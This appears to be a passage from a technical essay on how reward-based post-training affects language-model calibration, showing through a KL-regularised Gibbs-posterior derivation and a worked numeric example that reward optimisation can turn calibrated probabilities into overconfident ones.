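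Rewards could cause overconfidence in several ways. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses.

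Post-training changes more than the loss, however. The same review of earlier work cites Zhu and colleagues (2023), who found that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes of miscalibration. Instruction tuning normally uses log loss, but a model can be calibrated on its tuning conversations and overconfident on other questions, which is consistent with the theorem about the optimum. Comparing calibration before and after post-training therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Isolating it would require tuning two copies of one base model on the same questions and answers, one with log loss and the other with rewards.

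### Is reward training a Bayesian update?

There is a mathematical sense in which reward training resembles Bayes' rule. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, using the KL divergence multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Fan gives the standard proof that the best policy for a prompt $x$ is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y \mid x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(y' \mid x)/\beta}}$$

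where $r$ is the reward. The reference model takes the place of the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood. Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior, or a generalised Bayesian update. It is an ordinary Bayesian update only if $r/\beta$ is the log-likelihood of some evidence, up to a constant.

Rewards for correct answers generally aren't log-likelihoods. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the reference model gives them those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. If $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55, and the probability of A rises to 0.992. A calibrated model has become very overconfident, even though the answers were scored correctly and there was no new evidence about which one was right.

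This happens because the objective rewards choosing the likelier answer, whereas log loss rewards reporting how likely it is. The formula's resemblance to Bayes' rule is no evidence that the trained model reasons like a Bayesian, because any new policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as the old one is optimal for some reward. As Fan notes, practical algorithms reach this optimum only approximately.

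Reward training doesn't necessarily damage updating within a prompt. The Qwen2.5 models in the symbol-counting tests were instruction-tuned and still came close to the Bayesian forecast. The reasoning models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* updated their stated beliefs almost perfectly once they could write out the calculation.
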